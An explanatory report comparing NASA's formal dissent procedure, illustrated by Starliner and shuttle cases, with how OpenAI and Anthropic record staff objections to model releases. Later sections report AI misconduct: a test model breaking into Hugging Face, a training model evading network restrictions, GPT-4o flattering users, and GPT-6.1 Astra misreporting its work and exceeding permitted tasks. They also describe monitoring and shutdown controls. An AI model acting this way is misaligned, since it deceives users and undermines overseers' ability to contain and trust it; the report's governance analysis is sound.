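People at Goddard Space Flight Center have used the procedure itself, but few details are published. Hyde and colleagues each presented one example at their 2023 seminar. The first concerned a safe-hold mode, which a spacecraft enters after a fault, on the X-ray telescope XRISM, and the second concerned the laser in ATLAS, an instrument that measures the height of ice from orbit. The third was titled only "Class 1/Div 2". The slides give only the titles, not the arguments or results, so they are not evidence that a filed dissent changed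 a decision.

### What witnesses said about Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and it could dock only after four of them were working again. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the thrusters were reliable enough to bring the crew home. On 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

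In February 2025 NASA set up an independent team to investigate, and a year later it published the team's report. The report's section on how people worked together draws on 66 interviews with people ranging from line engineers to senior managers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Interviews are useful for learning why people kept quiet, which minutes rarely record. But people interviewed after a failure may remember having more doubts than they had at the time, and quotations do not show how many others agreed.

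In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), Michael Roberto, a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, quotes NASA's report at length. According to the report, leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew home in Starliner. Many people thought this premature. They believed that the programme's leaders had decided before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking up. "People said, 'Why bother?'" one witness recalled. Another compared opposing the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill".

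Even the technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored. The investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision on the crew's return. This is serious because ordinary engineers are supposed to turn to the technical authorities for help. Things improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key personnel.

Witnesses also remembered yelling, and one called the meetings "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". In September 2024 the programme's manager, Steve Stich, had said the discussions were tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". He and the witnesses may have been thinking of different meetings, but NASA's public statements at the time gave a much calmer picture of the argument.

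The investigators identified three root causes, none of them a faulty part:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the programme from the start, so it did not know enough about the spacecraft it was accepting.
- Boeing had not done enough systems engineering during design, and the thrusters ended up working outside the conditions for which engineers had qualified them.
- The Commercial Crew Program wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and this led it to accept more risk.

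NASA's hands-off approach made objecting harder, because engineers who doubted the thrusters had less data to support their case. NASA also wanted a second company to fly its astronauts, which gave managers a reason to resist bad news. According to the current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, witnesses routinely said that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. When the investigation came out, Aerospace America reported that engineers still did not know the physical cause of the thruster failures.

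NASA did not classify Starliner's thruster failures as a mishap during the flight. According to a panel member quoted by Gizmodo, NASA's outside safety panel concluded that this contributed to a long period in which nobody was sure who was responsible for the risk or had the authority to decide. NASA has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the $2 million threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

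The decision to bring Starliner back empty looks wise in hindsight. On the way down, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one working thruster for one direction of control. The investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. The people who urged caution got the result they wanted, although many of them felt nobody was listening.

### Whether anyone filed a formal dissent

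During the summer of 2024, rumours circulated of formal dissents over Starliner. NASA officials replied that they had not yet decided how to bring the crew home, so there was nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, said that most people wanted more work done first. Officials later described the decision to return the capsule empty as unanimous, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

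This explanation covers only the last decision. Before launch, NASA had also decided to accept the risk of thruster problems. The investigators criticised that decision because NASA had not settled whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. An engineer who disagreed could have filed a dissent then. Staff also do not have to wait until a decision is final to object. Under Goddard's guidance, they should take a conflict over an impending decision to a technical authority.

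It is unclear whether anyone filed a formal dissent. The press coverage and the extract Roberto quotes do not mention one, but that does not rule one out. The "governance intervention" could have started with a dissent, or senior officials could have stepped in on their own. The organisational section of the investigators' report is the place to check, as it has fewer redactions than the technical sections.

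The heat shield on Artemis I, NASA's uncrewed flight around the Moon, lost charred material in ways that engineers had not expected. For Artemis II, the crewed flight that followed, NASA kept the same basic design and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. It is also not established whether an employee filed a formal dissent against that decision, and public criticism of the heat shield would not show that one did.

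### How objections get lost

An objection is easily lost when someone voices it but never files it. Everyone in the room may remember the argument, but managers can truthfully say there was no dissent. O'Connor and Scolese avoided this by each writing a couple of sentences by hand. After a heated meeting, anyone who attended can check whether a document states the objection, who made it and who must decide. If none does, the objection has probably gone no further than the meeting.

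Objections also fail when the people raising them have to prove that something is dangerous. Some people involved with Starliner felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. This matters most when data are scarce, because an inconclusive test delays a launch only if managers have to prove safety. In the STS-119 reviews, "we don't understand this yet" was enough to delay a launch, whereas the engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia had to prove that there was a danger. A useful warning sign is a manager asking "Can you prove it will fail?" when nobody has shown that it will work.

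A dispute can also continue after the decision. Griffin chose the old ice-frost ramps in April 2006, but in June engineers were still arguing about how to classify the risk. Hale said the argument over definitions and process had gone on for about six weeks. Some of that work was useful because it established how serious the risk was and who had to accept it. But an argument can also continue without resolution if the losing side keeps raising it without asking anyone to reopen the decision.

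Fear for their careers may also keep engineers quiet. The published accounts of these cases do not document such fear, but someone too frightened to object might also be reluctant to tell an investigator why. The Starliner witness who said "Why bother?" was describing futility, which needs a different remedy. A ban on retaliation might reassure an engineer who is afraid of losing a job, but it will not persuade one who thinks the manager has already decided. That engineer needs to see objections change decisions, as they did on STS-119.

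### The complaint that dissent causes delay

Managers can have a legitimate complaint about dissent too. Someone who threatens to file one but never does can hold up a decision for weeks, because the manager has nothing specific to answer. Hyde and colleagues count this as a form of "churn", their word for disagreements that drag on without a resolution. They describe it in three forms:

- Someone strongly disagrees but does not file a dissent in good time, or uses the threat of one to delay a decision.
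- The programme accepts a risk, and people go on arguing about it because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution.
- Someone files a dissent, gets a decision from a level of management that they considered high enough, and still refuses to accept the risk.

According to the slides, the second form is the most common, although they include no figures. Their answer to the complaint is that managers usually get too few formal dissents, which is a problem because a formal dissent would force someone to settle the matter. They also include a warning against calling good engineering "churn". An engineer who asks for another test may have a good reason for slowing the project down.

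Goddard makes its technical authorities largely responsible for preventing churn. They are expected to seek out people who disagree and try to settle the dispute before anyone files a formal dissent. They should also warn the project manager if a dissent is likely and explain the reasons for it. Once someone files, the technical authority guides them through the process and makes sure the necessary data arrive on time. This is more active help than the agency-wide rules provide for.

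The argument for filing a formal dissent is convincing when the dispute is ready for a decision. It is weaker when facts are missing, because a higher manager could not judge the dispute any better. On STS-119, the engineers needed two more weeks and a better way to inspect the valves. Another layer of management could not have told them how fast cracks grew. A manager who complains about threatened dissents could reasonably ask the objector to file by a certain date and promise an answer by another.

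### The 2018 review and the missing numbers

In February 2017, NASA began a review of its whole system of technical authority, including the dissent procedure, to check whether the agency was still doing what the Columbia investigators had intended. The review led to five proposals, which two senior NASA councils discussed at a joint meeting on 12 April 2018. The councils kept the existing structure and the model of independent funding, but asked the chief financial officer to look for gaps in that funding.

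The review team proposed guidelines on how to turn an everyday disagreement into a formal one, the point at which people often give up. The Mission Support Council rejected the proposal and chose to publicise the existing path instead, according to the decision memo, NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). The council also asked for a faster route where appropriate, training for the workforce, and a renewed commitment from senior leaders to openness.

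NASA acted on some of this in its 2020 changes, but publicising the dissent procedure does not help engineers decide when to use it. NASA could have advised them, for example, to file a formal dissent after raising the same safety concern twice without getting a reasoned answer.

Neither the decision memo nor Goddard's slides give figures for how many dissents people had filed, how many had succeeded or how long they took. If NASA has published such figures elsewhere, they would be more useful than another well-known launch story. The cases that outsiders hear about tend to involve astronauts and very senior officials, while a dissent over a satellite's laser may be closer to what most engineers would face. A low yearly count could mean that projects settle their disputes early or that people have stopped bothering to file. NASA could find out which by also asking staff whether they had disagreed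 with an important decision and kept it to themselves.

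## Whether AI developers record dissent when they decide a release

OpenAI has not published a procedure like NASA's formal dissent for employees who think a model is too dangerous to release. Its rules set out who recommends a release, who decides and who can reverse the decision. They do not require anyone to record a minority view, pass it to a higher level or answer it. Anthropic has come closer by collecting comments on its risk assessments from staff and outsiders and publishing some of them, although nobody has to rule on an individual's objection.

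These findings concern published rules, and a company may have practices that its public framework doesn't mention. OpenAI, for example, could keep minutes of every objection, or its chief executive could answer every worried e-mail. But if a practice is unwritten, an employee whose manager holds back an objection cannot invoke it, and outsiders cannot check whether the company follows it.

### How OpenAI decides

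OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. It is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a new model might plausibly reach one of the framework's danger thresholds, the decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
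2. The Safety Advisory Group, which brings together OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research.
3. For a model over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
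4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protections too weak and proposes better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group looks a little like NASA's technical authorities, but it is less independent. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for a year at a time, can reappoint them, and picks the chair. OpenAI's framework does not provide for the separate pay and appraisal that protect NASA's technical authorities.

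The group also has less power, because OpenAI does not need its concurrence. Under the framework, the chief executive may accept a risk against the group's advice or decide without hearing from it, and the group cannot "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for making one person answer for the decision, as Griffin argued before STS-121. But OpenAI's rules do not provide for a document like the launch certificate on which O'Connor and Scolese wrote their objections.

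OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Suppose the group has nine members, and six think a model's protections against misuse are good enough, while three think the testers didn't attack them hard enough. The chair makes the final decision when one is needed, so the group can recommend release even if its members disagree. OpenAI then has to record the recommendation and the reasons for it. Whoever writes the record might well include the three members' argument, but no rule requires it, so the chief executive might never learn that a third of the group disagreed.

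Many of the people who tested the model will not belong to the group. Their best way to record dissent is probably through the Safeguards Report, which should include any "notable limitations" of the information in it. A tester who thinks an exercise was too easy can ask for the report to list that as a limitation. If the report does so, the group would see it in writing before making its recommendation. But the tester has no right to approve the wording, whereas a NASA dissenter has that right with the joint memo.

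Employees may also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive material. The framework has an urgent procedure for bringing fast-developing risks to the group, but this procedure does not give a second hearing to someone who has already been overruled.

### What the board hears

When OpenAI announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, it named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

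The committee therefore hears about a release from the people who decide it. It can demand reports, and a member could ask whether anybody disagreed. NASA depends less on someone asking, because its rule requires notifying the next level up about a dissent. OpenAI's board can overturn a release, but no rule requires anyone to tell the board why an employee thinks it should.

OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment.

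A NASA memo gives both sides' reasons, but the justification gives only those of the side that won. Its conditions could still be useful to someone who lost. For example, a security engineer might think users will get past a filter on hacking requests by splitting each request into harmless-looking parts. If her managers overrule her, she could ask them to write that their justification depends on the filter catching split requests. If users later defeat the filter this way, she could show that the company's reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has committed to reassessing the risk in that situation and updating its report as appropriate. But she has no right to have the condition included, so she would have to persuade the managers who overruled her.

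The table compares both OpenAI frameworks with NASA's checklist. "Silent" means that the frameworks contain no rule on that item, though people at OpenAI may still do what it describes.

| Feature | OpenAI's published rules | Match with NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any employee may raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or about its implementation | Partial: silent on disagreement with a permitted decision |
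| Joint statement | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards, including notable limitations | Silent on a statement agreed with the objector |
| Higher decider | The chief executive or a delegate decides after the advisory group's recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision | Partial: no rule sends an objection upward |
| Reasons | OpenAI documents the group's reasoning and the justification for accepting risk | Partial: nobody owes the objector a reply |
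| Appeal | The board and its committee can review decisions | Silent on an employee's right to ask them to |
| Record | OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning | Partial: silent on minority views |
| Protection | The Preparedness Framework refers to a separate policy on raising concerns | Silent on protection for dissent in the frameworks themselves |
| Independent help | The group may ask outside experts for an opinion | Partial: the experts advise the group, not the objector |

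OpenAI promises only to track and investigate possible noncompliance. An employee who thinks a recommendation is wrong might argue that "implementation" covers it, but an investigator who finds that the group read the right reports and followed the right steps has no reason to ask whether it reached the right answer.

Under the framework's rule for the most dangerous models, if a model reaches the "critical" level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. An employee could report a breach if development continued without any such standard. But if OpenAI wrote a standard that the employee thought far too weak, there would be no breach to report, and the rules provide no other route for the objection.

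### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic now builds its policy around Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publishes them with some sensitive details removed and aims to have credible outside experts review them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they give an overall picture of the company's risks every three to six months. They are meant to cover threats, evidence and protections, and to review past decisions. That review would be a natural place to record that someone had opposed a release and what came of it, though it would be too late to affect the release.

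Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Anthropic committed to asking internal teams for comments on its risk assessments. Before going ahead, the two officials had to send their decision and any comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. An internal critic's views could therefore reach people above the chief executive, which OpenAI's rules do not ensure. But the critic had no right to a reply or an appeal.

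Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and describes the new version's governance commitments as similar to the previous version's. Similar commitments may still differ in detail, so anyone who wants to raise dissent this way would first need to check that internal comments still go to the board and the Trust under the current version.

Anthropic has also made reviewers' disagreements with it public. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its intentions. Two reviews came out with the report, one by an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both accepted the overall estimate of the risk but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. Few companies publish criticism by their own staff, and doing so sets a good precedent for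 recording a minority view. However, the report dealt with a model that was already on sale, and the reviewers had been asked to criticise it, which an engineer on another team who opposed a coming release would not have been.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy authorised the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the Trust. These changes make it harder for management to pick friendly reviewers. Reviewers still depend on what the company gives them, and Anthropic has promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public review, as thezvi points out. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. If a Risk Report doesn't mention internal disagreement, readers cannot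 tell whether everyone agreed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

These companies have their own frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature that such policies share, meaning internal and external oversight to encourage companies to carry out the policies. A company can fit that description with a review council or an outside auditor and still have no rule about minority views, so METR's list does not show whether any of the four has one. OpenAI's silence is not evidence about the others either.

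Readers checking these frameworks can look for a rule on what happens after a reviewer objects to a release. If a framework says only that "leadership" may weigh "all relevant input", nobody has to record a particular objection. A hotline for reporting violations does not create that obligation either, because it has a different purpose.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its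 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

A dissent procedure can help with an underestimate like this only if somebody disagreed at the time, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for monitoring the model. The most concrete remedy was a technical one. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Because this adds about 20% to the computing power needed, someone may one day propose cutting it back, and engineers who object will need a way to raise their objections.

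On 28 September OpenAI also proposed that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

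A safety case would let a dissenter object to a specific claim. Suppose the case for continuing a training run rests on three claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff could stop the model in time. An engineer who doubts only the second claim can say so, and everyone can discuss what evidence would settle it. But if the team that wants to continue also writes the safety case, it may leave out the engineer's doubt. Readers would then see three well-supported claims and not know that anyone had disagreed.

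A rule on dissent would belong in the operational guidelines in OpenAI's proposal or in its rewritten Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI has added such a rule to either document, or whether any other developer adopted one after the summer.

OpenAI gave more details in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company now uses safety cases throughout training and accepts that they slow its releases. On 20 September, a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

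For a worried researcher, who may give the order matters more than the speed, impressive as it is. IT之家's summary does not identify anyone at OpenAI with a power like that of NASA's Center Directors to suspend an activity. If a researcher has to persuade a manager before anyone presses the button, the 35 seconds do not include the time that takes.

### What outside assessors may hear from staff

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will have access to material such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to some of the researchers responsible. OpenAI presented this as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies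 and the US president.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outsiders would get the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the November terms are much narrower and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Outside assessors could still be valuable allies for a dissenter, since they understand the technical issues and do not work for the managers involved. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo removes something, it can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms give Apollo's own disagreements a good chance of reaching the public.

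Employees' disagreements are harder for Apollo to report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The assessors may talk freely to a list of employees, but if anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

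If a researcher who is not on the list writes to Apollo to say that a release went ahead over her objection, she cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Apollo would also struggle to establish the facts independently, because OpenAI's rules did not require anyone to record her objection. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the fact that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without a formal record, those messages may be the only written evidence of an objection.

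Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. thezvi writes that the stated reason for their dismissal was some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

That same week, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company has a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Lawsuits like this could discourage a company from keeping written dissents, because a court may order it to hand them over. But a company that had recorded objections and answered them well would have evidence against such an allegation.

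### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide on a release had measured sycophancy.

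The testers' misgivings reached the people deciding, unlike the request for pictures of Columbia's wing. The deciders overruled the testers because theyKhad only impressions, while the other side had figures. "Felt slightly off" would probably not have met NASA's requirement of a clear rationale either. A joint memo might still have helped, because its section on agreed facts would have required both sides to write that nobody had measured whether the model flattered people. The users' approval would then have looked less reassuring, since people often enjoy flattery.

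The Preparedness Framework would not have helped the testers much, because flattery is not one of the three dangers it covers, and it applies to incremental updates mainly when a model's capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the trial figures looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates before launch, and to build tests for sycophancy. These changes should make it easier for testers with misgivings to persuade the company, but OpenAI did not promise to record the misgivings of testers who are overruled, refer them to someone more senior or give those testers an answer.

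### Who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

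GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in some ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name.

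Researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained the decision. None of these three accounts identifies anyone who opposed the release or mentions a vote, a memo or a dissent. They also leave open what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether anyone wanted to go ahead. All three draw on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, so they are not independent.

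A tester's job is to find problems such as a model giving a false account of its work, so reporting one is not dissent. If everyone at OpenAI accepted the results, nobody there needed a dissent procedure, just as the STS-119 engineers did not need one.

Someone still had to judge that the model's worse results on honesty and obedience outweighed its better persistence. Jain spoke of "a trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". People could reasonably disagree in either direction, and a product manager who thought OpenAI was being too cautious would have had as much reason to want a recorded decision as a worried tester would.

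The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. But it is weak evidence that the company now listens more to dissenting staff, because the researchers in 2026 had measurements, while the testers in 2025 had only their impressions. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution in September 2026, after a summer of security incidents and with some training already paused. A stronger test would be how OpenAI handles a model that scores well but that a few experienced testers still distrust.

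Transluce, one of the outside assessors, may eventually provide some information about whether OpenAI records dissent when it decides a release. The two organizations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. In its first assessment, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same restriction applies to the second, the public may learn little about a model that OpenAI never released.

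## Reporting a broken rule, and how it differs from dissent

A noncompliance report requires a broken rule. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often can't cite one, because the company's policy leaves that judgement to its executives.

The more a company leaves to judgement, the fewer objections can be reported as broken rules. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its first Responsible Scaling Policy after a year under it. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the deadline to six months and, according to the policy's changelog, stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Instead, it committed to making a case that each model was far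 enough from a dangerous level of capability.

Both changes were reasonable, since the best tests change often and a tight deadline can lead to rushed work. But they also changed what an employee could report. Before the revision, anyone who noticed a skipped test could check it against the policy. Afterwards, they would more often have to dissent by arguing that the remaining evidence was too weak. The same is true of Anthropic's current safety roadmap, because the company describes its contents as public goals rather than hard commitments.

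### How Anthropic handles a reported breach

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes that first version. AIWI is a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish such policies. Anthropic's reporting channel takes only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Unpublished internal policies covered other misconduct and violations of the law. Employees and board members can use the channel, and apparently research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models can too.

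Anthropic revised the reporting policy in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. Staff can now also ask informally about a possible breach. This should help someone who isn't sure whether a rule applies and doesn't want to accuse a colleague by mistake.

Version 3.4 of the scaling policy, in force since July 2026, sets out how Anthropic must handle a formal report:

1. The reporter gives their name or stays anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic was using NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, for anonymous reports.
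2. The reporter chooses who receives it. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.
3. Anthropic promptly investigates, corrects any breach it confirms, and documents the report and its findings.
4. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, confirmed or not. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

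Who receives these reports matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases and decides how to interpret the policy. If they went to that officer, an employee who thinks a release broke the rules could be reporting it to the person who approved it.

Anthropic promises to protect reporters from retaliation, but the scaling policy contains no promise of a reply and no deadline for one. In an earlier version of the system, an anonymous reporter received a password and could log in later to exchange messages with whoever was handling the report.

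An employee who only disagrees with a risk assessment must instead raise the disagreement in the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, this feedback still goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve a report, and to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Nobody is required to answer the employee, and Anthropic does not issue a report with each release.

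About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. By design, the review focuses on procedure rather than on whether the decisions were right, so it could catch a missing report but probably not a bad judgement.

### OpenAI's two kinds of concern

OpenAI published its policy first, in October 2024. In that three-page version, OpenAI (2024) told staff to speak up about misconduct. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, which adds a separate category for AI safety. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company can use the policy.

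Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentionally violating OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in the launch process and weak protections against known risks. Someone who thinks a model's safeguards are inadequate can therefore raise that concern without having to show that anyone broke a rule. This definition is broader than the Preparedness Framework, which mentions only possible violations and implementation problems.

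OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from dissent. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a rule. The reporter should normally get an update within 30 days and hear about the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

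OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they did, or it may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation.

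This is the closest thing to a dissent channel in OpenAI's published rules, but Compliance reviews how people reached the decision and does not have to review the decision itself. At NASA, a more senior manager would have to decide the dispute. An OpenAI employee has no right to take a concern to the board, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way to appeal. AIWI praised the new deadlines, but they apply only to misconduct. OpenAI will tell someone who raises a safety concern when the review is over, but it sets no deadline and does not promise to give reasons.

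A breach of the Preparedness Framework could go through either process, depending on whether someone broke the rule intentionally. The reporter will often not know this, so it would be sensible to describe the facts, quote the rule and ask Compliance to consider the report under both processes.

OpenAI also advises staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions and sound reasons, and debated it properly. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair advice for most disagreements at work, but people who disagree about a risk often disagree about whether the reasoning was sound. OpenAI leaves employees to judge that alone before deciding whether to speak up.

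### Protection in practice

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, so on paper it protects dissenters as well as people who report a breach. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so whether a critic's bad appraisal counts as retaliation could be disputed. AIWI points out that the policy does not make this promise legally binding beyond what the law already requires. Most American technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

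Staff may go to a government authority without telling OpenAI. They must otherwise keep the company's secrets, a limit OpenAI (2026) repeated when it announced the new policy. Outside evaluators such as METR are not government authorities, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

This distinction may have mattered to Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in early October 2026. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that they dispute the company's charge and say they dealt with outsiders no more than their jobs required. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without explaining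 it, and that the Wall Street Journal traced the firings to a leak investigation.

Koch leads AIWI and Wiblin openly wants more pressure on AI companies, so neither is a neutral source, and neither shows that any of the three had used the Raising Concerns Policy. But a researcher whose job includes talking to evaluators would now have good reason to get written permission for what they share.

AIWI warns that reporting inside a company can be risky in any industry, citing figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. People who had first reported internally made up 75% of successful cases in 2021 but 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, but treating them as one gives a rough estimate that internal reporters suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of everyone else. Part of the gap exists because a company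 can't punish someone it doesn't know about.

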